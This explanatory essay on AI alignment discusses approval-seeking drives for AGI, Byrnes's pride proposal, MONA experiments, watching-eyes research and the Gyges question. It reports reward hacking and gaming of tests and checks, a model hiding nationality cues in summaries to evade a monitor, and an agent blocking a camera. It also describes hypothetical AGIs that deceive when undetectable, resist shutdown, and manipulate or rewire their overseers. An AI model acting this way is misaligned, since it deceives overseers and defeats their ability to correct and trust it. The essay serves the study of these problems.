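Byrnes sees pride as a natural example of a trick that the alignment researcher Abram Demski described in 2018. Demski began with an agent that has a utility function, a piece of code that scores possible futures. If the agent wants this code to output a high number later, its best plan is to rewrite the code. The trick is to have the agent score its plans with the code it has now, so that plans to rewrite the code usually score badly. For example, if the current code scores futures by how many people are healthy, a future in which people are ill gets a low score even if the rewritten code would output a million.

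Demski credited the trick to Daniel Dewey, who had credited it to Nick Hay in 2011. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna analysed it in detail in 2019 under the name "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function.

Demski then replaced the code with a person. An agent can use Hugh's judgement in two ways:

- **Future rating:** choose the plan *p* that maximises E[H_later(what Hugh experiences after *p*)].
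- **Present judgement:** choose the plan *p* that maximises E[H_now(*p* and its predicted consequences)].

E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes. H_later is Hugh as the plan leaves him, so the agent can raise its score by deceiving or brainwashing him. H_now is Hugh before the agent acts, and no plan can change that. Under H_now, a plan to brainwash Hugh scores poorly because he hates the idea today.

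Demski linked this approach to Christiano's approval-directed agents. In Arbital's example, an agent named Arthur takes whichever action has the highest expected rating from its overseer, Hugh. Since the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh could oversee many such agents while doing something else.

### Alex's choice in numbers

Suppose Hugh asks Alex whether he has checked all the figures in their report. Alex has checked only half. If he admits it, Hugh will be a little disappointed but will respect his candour, which is worth 3 to Alex. If he says yes, Hugh will be delighted, which is worth 6, but there is a 5% chance that Hugh will find out, which would be worth −20. The lie's expected value is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.7.

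While deciding, Alex also imagines Hugh's reaction. The imagined Hugh knows what Alex is planning, as Smith's impartial spectator would, and scores the admission 1 and the lie −1. Alex is human and cares about both the real Hugh and the imagined one, so he adds their scores for each option.

| Plan | Real Hugh later | Imagined Hugh now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | 4.7 | −1 | 3.7 |

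An agent that cared only about the real Hugh's later reaction would lie, while one that cared only about the imagined Hugh's reaction would tell the truth, even if the lie were certain to work. Alex also tells the truth, but its reward for doing so is only 0.3 higher than for lying.

Suppose Alex comes to imagine Hugh as slightly more relaxed about small lies, and the imagined Hugh's score for the lie rises from −1 to −0.5. The total for lying becomes 4.2 and Alex lies, although the real Hugh hasn't changed. Alex would also lie if the imagined Hugh's score stayed at −1 but Alex became good enough at lying to remove the risk, since the total would then be 6 − 1 = 5.

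Byrnes grants that someone like Alex may go through with a deception if other considerations outweigh his pride. An AGI with a human-like approval drive would have the same mixture of motives. Giving the imagined Hugh's approval more weight would protect the AGI from the temptation to deceive that comes with skill, but it would also make the AGI depend even more on picturing Hugh correctly.

### Testing foresight against results

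A team at Google DeepMind has tested part of this idea with trained agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to care only about the reward for their current step, while an overseer added approval for steps that seemed useful for the future. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise:

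reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces this with:

reward now + overseer's approval of this action

In MONA, the overseer can think years ahead, but the approval must depend on whether the action looks sensible, not on how it turns out. The agent then has no reason to set up a trick that would increase its reward later. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target. By Byrnes's definition, though, MONA's reward is still behaviourist, because the overseer judges visible actions and doesn't read the agent's thoughts.

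In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Training with MONA earned less reward but produced programs that did better on thorough tests the model hadn't seen.

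In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalties but still conveyed nationality through its tone, summarising a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally while expressing doubts about those of an otherwise identical English teacher. Changing the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but had little effect on those of the MONA model, which scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

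The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. If pushing in one box took 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 20, for example, the total rewards would be 0.90 and 1.80.

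The result most relevant to Demski's argument came from changing the source of approval in the loan task. The researchers gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and used the result as approval, instead of asking whether the summary looked right. The agent was still short-sighted, but it went back to hiding hints of nationality in its summaries because the frozen model responded to them. Approval based on foresight had prevented this cheating.

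These were small, artificial tasks, and the two with language models were only two steps long. MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to fool the overseer about the present step. It can't prevent sycophancy in a single answer, for example, or stop a model from writing a program that just lists the answers to its own tests. Byrnes mainly objects that MONA would limit what an AGI could do. He also doubts that short-term training guarantees short-term desires, noting that his ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan.

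### When Hugh doesn't understand the plan

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it.

An approval-directed agent, Arthur, is also limited by the ability of the human overseer, Hugh. According to Arbital, Arthur's decisions are only as good as the less capable of the two could make, because he takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Byrnes imagines an AGI working on nanotechnology that wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An accurate model of Hugh would predict that he has no opinion about them, because he has never heard of them.

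Arbital's *Act based agents* suggests that overseers could keep up with AI help and enough time. It might be fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed rewarding the AGI for explaining its ideas until the simulated human understood them well enough to rerun the experiments. Both suggestions would help with ideas that are only unfamiliar, but the AGI would have to wait for a person, real or simulated, to catch up.

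Relying on a more capable judge has its own risks. Farquhar and colleagues consider asking a prediction market how useful each step will be. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden hints about nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the cheating without understanding it.

Even when Hugh understands a plan, the way he rates it matters. In an example from Arbital, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but expects Hugh to know whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing safely, −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses, and 0 for waiting, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so Arthur waits.

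### When the imagined Hugh is wrong

No person could inspect an AGI's plans one at a time. Byrnes points out that even a human considers several plans every second, and that an AGI's plans would be expressed in concepts people can't understand. The AGI would need a learned model of Hugh, the human approver, to evaluate its plans, and the model's evaluations would sometimes differ from his.

Christiano thought approval-directed agents could tolerate many such mistakes. Arbital argues that even a very rough model of people is enough to know that they wouldn't approve of being killed. With many slightly wrong models of Hugh, an agent would still know to ask him what he wants and not to manipulate him, and his answers would help correct the model. Alex's case is less reassuring, because half a point was enough to make him lie. Murder is much further from acceptable than a small lie, so an imagined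 Hugh might reliably rule out obvious atrocities while failing to stop gradual dishonesty.

Searching through many plans makes the errors worse. Suppose an AGI thinks of 1,000 misleading ways to answer Hugh's question, and the real Hugh would score each of them at −1 if he understood it. The imagined Hugh's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The luckiest plan will typically get about 3.2 points too many, for a score of 2.2, which beats the honest answer's score of 1. The AGI picks the plan with the highest score, which is likely to be one that the imagined Hugh has misjudged, even though the AGI wasn't trying to fool him.

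A commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, such as five standard deviations. If the honest answer is familiar and has an uncertainty of only 0.1, its score falls from 1 to 0.5, while the misleading answer's score falls from 2.2 to −2.8. Byrnes had argued that penalising unfamiliar plans would also stop an AI from having original ideas. The commenter replied that the AI could investigate a promising idea cautiously, and that the penalty would shrink as it learned more. The penalty is a sensible remedy for random errors, but it requires the AGI to know when it is uncertain. If the AGI confidently believes that Hugh doesn't mind misleading answers, the penalty will be too small to correct the mistake.

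### To keep updating or to stop

The obvious way to correct the agent's model of Hugh is to keep learning from the real Hugh. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes explains why he finds both continuing and stopping this learning unacceptable, a problem he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma.

If the updates continue, the AGI eventually reaches situations in which the feedback no longer means what its designers intended. For example, new technology might let it deceive Hugh in ways he can't detect, and his pleasure would then train the imagined Hugh to approve of deception. If the updates stop, the imagined Hugh keeps his old reactions while the AGI's understanding of the world keeps changing. He might still hate false statements but have no reaction to an AGI that misleads people by choosing which of a million true documents they see.

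People face a version of this problem. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay worried that no feedback loop corrects the approval of fictional characters when it departs from what is good. In the *Notes*, Byrnes's inner pessimist argues that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and a real chance of getting caught, because people start to behave badly or irrationally in isolation or with unchecked power. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also says that if people do need such contact, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AGI.

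Byrnes leans towards continuing to update, mainly because human societies do. He would also postpone the worst surprises by having his truth-seeking AGI think about new technologies before anyone builds them. But he thinks hard philosophical reflection could transform an AGI's concepts even if nothing in the world had changed, so this wouldn't remove the problem. If the AGI can fool the real Hugh, continued updating would also train the imagined Hugh on every successful deception.

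A smaller version of the dilemma has already appeared in an experiment by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, in which agents learned to predict what their group would punish. In one of the two games, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster as it took up more of the field, so the agents did best if they all planted the same one. Half of them got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. All of them preferred eating to planting. They could zap one another with a beam that froze the victim for a while, and a second zap soon afterwards took 10 points from the victim.

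Every agent could see a public record of who had zapped whom, and who had had the chance but held back. Each used this record to train its own classifier, a program that estimated the probability that the group would disapprove of what another agent was doing. The classifier then determined an extra reward:

- +α for zapping someone when this probability was at least 0.5
- −β for zapping someone when it was below 0.5
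- 0 for not zapping

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agents got this reward for punishing as the group would, but no extra reward for obeying its norms. They learned to obey to avoid the beam.

Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour of berry and earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. They also cooperated better than groups without it in the other game, which involved cleaning up pollution. But some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred. If early accidents led agents to punish anyone who didn't plant blue, the classifiers learned that as the norm and the agents enforced it.

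This bears on the question of how punishment could start in a group where nobody yet expects approval for punishing. The agents already had selfish reasons to zap one another, such as competition over berries, and the classifiers turned accidental patterns of zapping into norms. That resembles Byrnes's two-step account, except that the programmers built in the motive to punish as the group does.

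Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they continued the training in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They couldn't establish why. Agents that had begun to cooperate may still have been zapped at random, which would have trained the classifiers to label cooperation as bad. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise bad behaviour once the norm had made it rare.

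In the experiment, freezing the model of other people's disapproval worked better than updating it. But the rules of the game never changed, and the agents couldn't invent anything new. An AGI that could invent new things would make a frozen model out of date, and the experiment couldn't test that half of Byrnes's dilemma.

### Building it in code

The *Notes* list three ingredients that programmers would need to give an AGI something like the human circuit.

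The AGI must first have concepts of human emotions that its reward function can find and read. Programmers could give the AGI its own emotions and copy the brain's method of applying them to others. They could also let it watch many videos of people, then search its network for the concepts it had formed and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second approach, but the updating dilemma would apply to the labels as the AGI's concepts changed. He doubts that writing the concepts by hand would work, because most of the work is connecting them to everything else the AGI knows.

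The AGI must also use these concepts when it deals with people. An AGI that understood emotions perfectly might still think of Hugh only as an obstacle or a source of electricity. Byrnes would copy the brain by using detectors for faces and voices to draw the AGI's attention to a person's feelings, and perhaps by adding a small reward for paying attention to people at all. Existing machine learning can supply the detectors. He would tune them to people and not animals, reasoning that the AGI would then treat animals well because people want it to.

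Finally, thoughts about people's feelings must trigger the reward. Videos could give the AGI practice at sympathy, but not at approval, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AGI. To get practice at approval, it would have to talk to real people who could form an opinion of it. Programmers could also use video classifiers to choose whose approval counted, though that creates other problems.

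The largest gap in Byrnes's proposals is a detailed account of how human emotions and moods work. All of his methods for giving an AGI emotional concepts would benefit from one, but he doesn't know how to get it soon. A complete map of the connections in a human brain might make such an account possible, though interpreting the map would take a great deal of work. He is also unsure whether the desire-first route to pride would require the AGI to feel human-like emotions itself. If so, searching the AGI's network for concepts of other people's emotions wouldn't be enough.

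## Whether approval seekers behave well when nobody is watching

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would do the same, because people act justly only when they have to, but he hopes Socrates will refute this view.

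An AGI's approval drive could deter it from a forbidden act in two ways. First, it could make the AGI fear discovery with strength p × L, where p is the probability that someone finds out and L is how bad the disapproval would feel. Second, it could make the act itself feel bad by some amount k, whether or not anyone finds out. The Gyges question is whether k is greater than zero when the AGI is certain that nobody will find out.

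Even if it is, k may be too small to matter. Suppose the forbidden act is worth 5 to the AGI and L is 100. A 10% chance of discovery stops the AGI even if k is zero, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is only 1, so the AGI holds back only if k is more than 4. With no chance of discovery, k has to be more than 5.

Psychologists and economists cannot make people certain that nobody will ever know what they did. They can only make them feel more or less observed, and try to infer from that how people would behave if they were certain.

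### Pictures of eyes

If fear of disapproval is partly automatic, a picture of eyes might trigger it even when people know they are alone. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts tested this in a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the researchers put up a picture of eyes as in weeks when they put up a picture of flowers. *Do Images of 'Watching Eyes' Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* (Bateson, Callow and colleagues, 2013) lists other early successes, in which pictures of eyes reduced litter on cafeteria tables and bicycle thefts on a campus.

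The effect was smaller when Nettle et al. (2013) pooled seven studies of the dictator game, with 887 people in total. In this game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Images of eyes increased the odds that people gave something by a factor of 1.39, but didn't reliably increase the average gift. If half the players give something without the eyes, about 58% would give something with them.

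Stefanie Northover, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes two larger analyses of whether images of eyes make people more generous. One covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants, and the other covered whether they gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant effect. Northover adds that the conditions under which the images seem to work differ between studies. One study found an effect only in men, another only when few people were around, and another only when many were.

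More recent analyses that include other kinds of behaviour give the idea more support. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 216 results from 91 articles and found a small effect overall, estimated to raise the share of people who behave well from 50% to about 56%.

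Nettle (2022) defends the coffee-room result in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*. He argues that most failures to find the effect come from laboratories, where people already know that an experimenter is watching and tend to be generous anyway. In the coffee room, people didn't know they were in an experiment, few real people were around, and most people weren't paying.

This is a fair objection, but some field evidence goes against him. For *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, researchers dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, some in envelopes printed with stylised eyes. The eyes made no significant difference to how many letters came back. Wang and colleagues also found that the type of experiment didn't significantly change the size of the effect.

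Even a large effect wouldn't answer the Gyges question, because it would show both that fear of disapproval can operate without a real observer and that people behave worse when nothing reminds them of one. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) comes closer to Byrnes's theory, in which people respond to imagined approvers. Participants who imagined eyes gave more to charity, but not more to a stranger.

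### Real observers and quiet exits

Real observers affect behaviour more clearly than pictures do, but the effect is not large. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The correlation between being observable and behaving generously or helpfully was 0.141, so observability accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. However, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, found that neither pictures of eyes nor making decisions public increased giving.

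In the pooled data, being observed increased generosity more when people expected their choices to affect how others treated them during the experiment, and when they played repeatedly. This suggests that some of the extra generosity was meant to secure better treatment later, which is the kind of generosity a powerful AGI would have least reason to show. The average effect of observation was small, which is more encouraging because people evidently don't turn selfish as soon as the observers leave, although most participants still knew that somebody would see the data.

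In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) separated caring about other people from caring about what they think. Participants in a dictator game decided how to divide $10 with a stranger. The experimenters then offered them the option to leave with $9, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third took it.

Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have money would also have stayed, since they could give $1 and still keep $9, the same amount they would get for leaving. Leaving makes sense for someone who doesn't want to give but also doesn't want to disappoint the stranger. Hardly anyone paid to leave when the stranger wouldn't learn about the game either way.

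This counts against a simple approval drive. These people spent a dollar to keep someone from thinking badly of them, and that person ended up with nothing. *Giving in dictator games* describes similar behaviour when only the person dividing the money knows how much there is. People want to appear to follow the norm of fairness, but they use their private knowledge to keep more.

Some people's generosity doesn't seem to depend on an audience. In 2011, Keise Izuma and colleagues asked autistic adults and a matched comparison group to make real donations to charity, with and without an observer in the room. The comparison group gave more when observed, while the autistic participants gave the same either way. Both groups did better on an attention task when observed, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer. The study was small, and it doesn't establish that they were indifferent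 to other people's opinions in general. But it suggests that people can give without managing their reputation, so a designer who wants generosity may not need an approval drive to get it.

### What survives anonymity

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published a model in 2006 that helps to explain this mixture. In their account, people consider how much they value a good deed, what they'll be paid for it, and what it will reveal about them, both to others and to themselves. In a simplified version, a person does the deed if:

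v + y − c + (x + s) × R > 0

Here v is how much the person values the deed itself, y is any payment, and c is the cost. R is the gain in reputation, the difference between how generous people think helpers are and how generous they think everyone else is. The weight x is how much the person cares about this gain in other people's eyes, and it falls to zero if nobody can see the deed. The weight s is how much the person cares about it in their own eyes.

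Suppose that v is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 10, that helping costs 8, and that nobody pays for it. If everyone with a v above 4 helps, the helpers have an average v of 7 and the rest have an average of 2, so R is 5. (With an even spread, R is 5 wherever the cut-off falls.) The model then gives these results:

| Situation | x | s | People who help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
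| Others can see | 0.6 | 0.2 | v above 4 | 60% |
| Nobody can see | 0 | 0.2 | v above 7 | 30% |
| Nobody can see, and people don't care about self-image | 0 | 0 | v above 8 | 20% |

Anonymity halves the number of helpers in this example. Most of those who remain value the deed enough to do it for its own sake, and the others help because they would think less of themselves if they didn't. (In the full model, paying people can backfire, because onlookers then can't tell whether someone helped out of generosity or for the money.)

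Bénabou and Tirole propose that people judge their own character by their past actions because they remember what they did but forget why. Experiments on deliberate ignorance fit this idea. Participants who could find out with one click whether a profitable choice would hurt another player often chose not to, and then made the profitable choice. This also happened when the experimenters couldn't link choices to people, which suggests that participants were mainly protecting their opinion of themselves.

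An AGI that could always look up its own motives would learn nothing new about itself by behaving honestly in secret, so it might have no self-image to protect by doing so. Byrnes's account of pride avoids this problem. If an AGI gets its reward from imagining an approver's reaction, it can know exactly why it acted and still enjoy imagining that reaction. It would then behave well in secret if this pride, together with any value it placed on the act itself, outweighed the temptation to misbehave. The dice experiments suggest that most people have some private motive for honesty, but an AGI's designers would have to build one in.

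### An orchard, a river and a reputation

A team at DeepMind gave artificial agents a reward for reputation and compared them with people playing the same game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first reported the results, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

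In the game, called Clean Up, five players earn points by picking apples in an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river, and stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Any player can clean the river, but can't pick apples while doing so, so each player would like someone else to clean.

The researchers recruited 120 people and put them into groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a different colour and the screen showed everyone's recent cleaning. It also played seven anonymous rounds, in which the other players looked the same and people could see only their own cleaning record. Half the groups started with the anonymous rounds. People cleaned significantly more when others could identify them, and their groups earned more.

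The artificial agents received points for apples plus a second reward:

−α × max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0)

The value of α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20, so agents were penalized far more for cleaning less than the group average than for cleaning more. Suppose α is 2.7, β is 0.18 and the group's average cleaning score is 10. An agent that matches the average gets no penalty, an agent with a score of 6 gets a penalty of 2.7 × 4 = 10.8, and an agent with a score of 14 gets a penalty of 0.18 × 4 = 0.72.

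The researchers trained 120 agents with accurate information about one another's cleaning and another 120 with information too noisy to be much use. As with the people, the agents with accurate information cleaned more and earned more. Both people and agents also took turns at the river more often when they could tell one another apart.

McKee and colleagues present this as a model of the motive for reputation, and it matches the human pattern, but it is weaker evidence on the Gyges question than it seems. Identification exposed people to disapproval, but it also let them see whose turn it was, and Hughes and colleagues found that turn-taking accounted for at least part of the benefit. Some of the drop in cooperation under anonymity may therefore have come from confusion about who was doing what, rather than from people taking advantage of being hidden. Hughes and colleagues do not claim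 that reputation must be what makes people cooperate in the game.

The artificial reward also has little to do with opinions. It depends on how much an agent actually cleaned compared with the others, so an agent would gain nothing by just looking busy. Most of the worry about an AGI is that it could fool real approvers. The formula also doesn't reward cleaning in itself. Agents are penalised only for falling behind the others, so there is no penalty if nobody cleans.

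Finally, the researchers tested each agent only under the conditions in which it had trained, so the anonymous agents never had good information about their reputation to learn from. A better test of the Gyges question would have imitated the shepherd's ring by training agents to clean while others could identify them, then hiding their identities to see whether they kept cleaning. If they had stopped at once, their cleaning would have depended on being identifiable. If they had stopped gradually, it would have been a habit that they unlearned through new experience.

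### When discovery becomes unthinkable

Byrnes argues both sides of the question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. His inner pessimist starts from the shame he feels when he imagines someone catching him in a lie. The pessimist claims that he imagines this only because getting caught seems at least slightly plausible. A vastly more capable AGI could think of lies that nobody would ever uncover, and the idea of being caught would make no more sense to it than a "static spinning spherical octagon", so it would feel no shame about lying. The pessimist concludes that the desire for approval can produce some cooperation among people with comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but won't make a superintelligence treat humans well.

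The optimist replies that Byrnes feels this shame even over lies that the other person wouldn't mind. On this view, he mainly fears falling short of his own standard, in private as well as in public, rather than the consequences.

Most of this reply misses the pessimist's point, which was about p, the chance of being found out. It shows that Byrnes's shame doesn't depend much on L, the harm from being found out. Someone might feel terrible about a discovery that would do them no harm, and still feel nothing about a lie that couldn't be discovered. Only the remark about private failure answers the objection directly, and it depends on one man's introspection. Smith's claim that criminals nobody suspected have confessed out of guilt helps a little, though even they may have imagined somebody finding out.

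Byrnes also argues that gut feelings don't immediately follow beliefs. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may be anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out. A person who is sure that a lie is safe may likewise feel uneasy about it because it resembles lies that went badly. Byrnes thinks approval almost always affects people in this way, if only slightly, at least in the short term.

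It is less clear that the unease would last in an AGI. Few people have the chance to tell thousands of perfectly safe lies, but an AGI talking to many people at once might tell that many in a day. If its unease came from a resemblance to lies that had gone badly, it would soon have told many that hadn't. Its designers could stop it from learning that such lies are safe, but they would then have to decide what else it should stop learning about people's reactions.

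Fear of getting caught can also look like good character for a long time. Byrnes points out that a ruthless, risk-averse AGI would wait until it had a really good plan. Its designers could watch it turn down every opportunity to deceive them and conclude that it was honest, when it had only judged that the opportunities weren't good enough. As it became more capable, it would get better opportunities, and its behaviour could change even if its motives didn't.

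Byrnes thinks pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. He has in mind the desire-first route, on which an AGI would come to take pride in honesty because it loved understanding things. This position is sensible, but it leaves the Gyges question open for any actual machine. A designer would need to know that the AGI had this pride and that the pride was strong enough, since an AGI that could deceive anyone would face much larger temptations than most people do.

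### Reputation among equals

Evolutionary theorists have asked why people have a conscience at all, since a clever cheat would seem to do better. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt help people by committing them to honesty. Everyone wants a partner who won't cheat even when he could gain by it. If people can recognise such partners, partly because real emotions are hard to fake, honest people get the best partnerships, and these can be worth more than what they lose by not cheating.

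In *Moral Reputation* (2012), Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard argue that the most reliable way to seem moral is to be moral. Someone who is good only when it benefits them has to keep working out whether anyone is watching, and will sometimes misjudge. Gossip then spreads news of their bad behavior to people who weren't there.

Suppose a person gains 1 point for each successful cheat and loses 100 if caught. Someone who cheats only when it looks safe, but misjudges this once in 50 times, gains 49 points and loses 100 over 50 such chances, for a total of −51. Someone with a conscience, who never cheats, does better, with 0. Now suppose an AGI misjudges only once in 1,000 times. Over 1,000 chances it gains 999 points and loses 100, for a total of 899. If it were also so powerful that nobody could punish it or refuse to deal with it, it would lose even less when caught.

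Both theories therefore assume that people are roughly as good at detecting cheats as others are at cheating. Byrnes adds another reason why approval evolved to be rewarding in itself: people are poor planners. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the harm will matter later. Similarly, someone who valued other people's goodwill only as a means to an end might often forget to maintain it, or not bother. An AGI that planned well wouldn't have this weakness, so it would gain nothing from caring about approval for its own sake.

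This explains why people evolved the drive, but it doesn't imply that the drive would stop working in a powerful AGI. A drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful, just as people still crave sugar when they have far too much of it.

The evolutionary argument is a stronger objection to the hope that an AGI without a drive for approval would become honest by learning that honesty benefits it. People usually learn this because those they try to fool are about as clever as they are, but an AGI much cleverer than everyone around it would often get away with lying.

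### Language models under test

Today's language models already raise a version of this problem, although nobody has given them an innate approval drive. Evaluators reported in 2026 that newer models more often recognise that they are probably being tested, and that models tend to behave better when they think so. This doesn't establish that they want approval, since a model may have learned from human text how people act under examination, or learned in training what graders reward. But it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. The designers of an AGI with an approval drive would face the same difficulty. To find out how it behaved unobserved, they would have to watch it while convincing it that they weren't, and this would get harder as it became more capable.

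## Manipulating the people whose approval is wanted

An AGI that could lie without being caught might also change the people it wanted to please. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's inner pessimist imagines a superintelligence that wants human admiration. It brainwashes people into adoring fans, then modifies their brains so that they can feel far more adulation than any human has ever felt. It then has no need to fool them, because their adoration is real.

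### Why a capable agent would manipulate

The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The agent wants people to approve of it in the future.
2. Their approval is a state of their minds.
3. A capable agent can produce this state more cheaply by manipulating people than by earning their approval.
4. Nothing else the agent wants outweighs the gain.

An agent that only took pride in its present conduct wouldn't meet the first premise. But Byrnes expects an approval drive to make an agent want future approval too, as people do.

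The argument assumes that approval is a state of mind, which seems obvious, and that the agent wants that state however it comes about. Many people would feel cheated by love that came from a potion, because they want to be loved for a reason. Similarly, an agent that wanted only free and informed approval would gain nothing by drugging its approvers. But a programmer can't count on an agent having this preference, because the circuit Byrnes proposes for humans responds to another person's pleasure regardless of its cause.

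Manipulation also has to be easier than honest work, and greater ability doesn't guarantee that. A superintelligence that could rewire brains could probably cure diseases too, and grateful patients would sincerely approve of it. The pessimist's scenario suggests why it might still manipulate people. Honest work can earn only as much approval as ordinary human brains can feel, so an agent that wants more has to change the brains.

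The last premise depends on how bad manipulating people feels to the agent, whether or not anyone finds out. This aversion is k, as with other forbidden acts. Suppose honest work earns an AGI approval worth 10 a year and takes effort worth 4, for a net gain of 6. Misleading people earns the same 10, takes effort worth 1, and carries an expected loss of 1 from possible exposure, for a net gain of 8. The AGI stays honest if k is more than 2. Later it learns to rewire its approvers and can get adulation worth 1,000 a year. After subtracting 50 for the rewiring, the net gain in the first year is 950, so k now has to be more than 944, and an aversion of 5 is no longer enough.

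The programmers could cap the reward, so that even unlimited adulation was worth only 10 a year. Rewiring people would then lose the AGI 40 in the first year. After that, it would collect 10 a year without working, which is 4 more than it gets from honest work, and within 13 years its total reward would be higher than if it had worked honestly. A cap makes manipulation much less tempting, but an agent that plans far enough ahead could still prefer it.

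### From flattery to altered minds

Manipulation is worse when it leaves the approver less able to notice it and object. Suppose Dana, the town engineer, comes to rely on an AGI for all her flood planning.

The AGI might start by flattering Dana, calling her drainage scheme brilliant. She still has all the facts, and she can discount the praise once she notices that the AGI praises everything she does. Selective reporting is more serious because it distorts her picture of the town. The AGI sends her true reports about the pumps that worked and says nothing about the pumps that failed. It might then deceive her outright by telling her it has inspected a culvert when it hasn't, though she could still find out by sending someone to look.

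Making people dependent on the AGI takes that option away. It does so much of the work that Dana's staff forget how to do it, until nobody in the town can check its plans or manage without it. This is hard to tell from good service, since anyone who does a job well for years becomes hard to replace.

Finally, the AGI could alter Dana's mind, using drugs, brain implants or years of persuasion tailored to her. She could then learn everything it had done and still adore it, whereas she would be angry if she learned that it had only deceived her.

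### Approval now and approval later

Byrnes argues that seeking immediate approval leads to sycophancy, while seeking eventual approval leads to brainwashing. An AGI that wants Hugh to like its next answer has to work with his existing preferences, so it will look for the answer he will like best, whether or not it is correct. Byrnes gives the example of asking an AGI for a plan to make AGI safe. Experts disagree about such plans, so some must already have been convinced by wrong ones, and an AGI could convince them of another wrong plan.

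An AGI that wants Hugh's approval ten years from now can spend that time manipulating him. It also has reasons to stop anyone from switching it off and to keep rival AIs from winning him over. Controlling Hugh and everyone who might influence him is a more reliable plan than flattery, though flattery may still be useful.

Hugh's eventual approval is a better target than his immediate approval if the assistant can't control what he will think next year, because by then he will have followed its advice and seen how it turned out. An answer that flatters him today may lose his approval later. Once an agent is capable enough to control his later opinion, eventual approval becomes the worse target. Tests on weaker agents could easily make it look safer than it is.

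Rewarding immediate approval also has problems, since an agent can lie in a single answer. Byrnes's inner optimist suggests accepting this and giving a sycophantic AGI only tasks that people can check. If Hugh can run a program and see whether it works, the AGI can't please him for long with one that doesn't. The pessimist replies that no checkable task would protect the world from the next group's AGI. That reply depends on Byrnes's assumption that dangerous rivals are close behind. The optimist's suggestion is good for someone who just wants reliable software.

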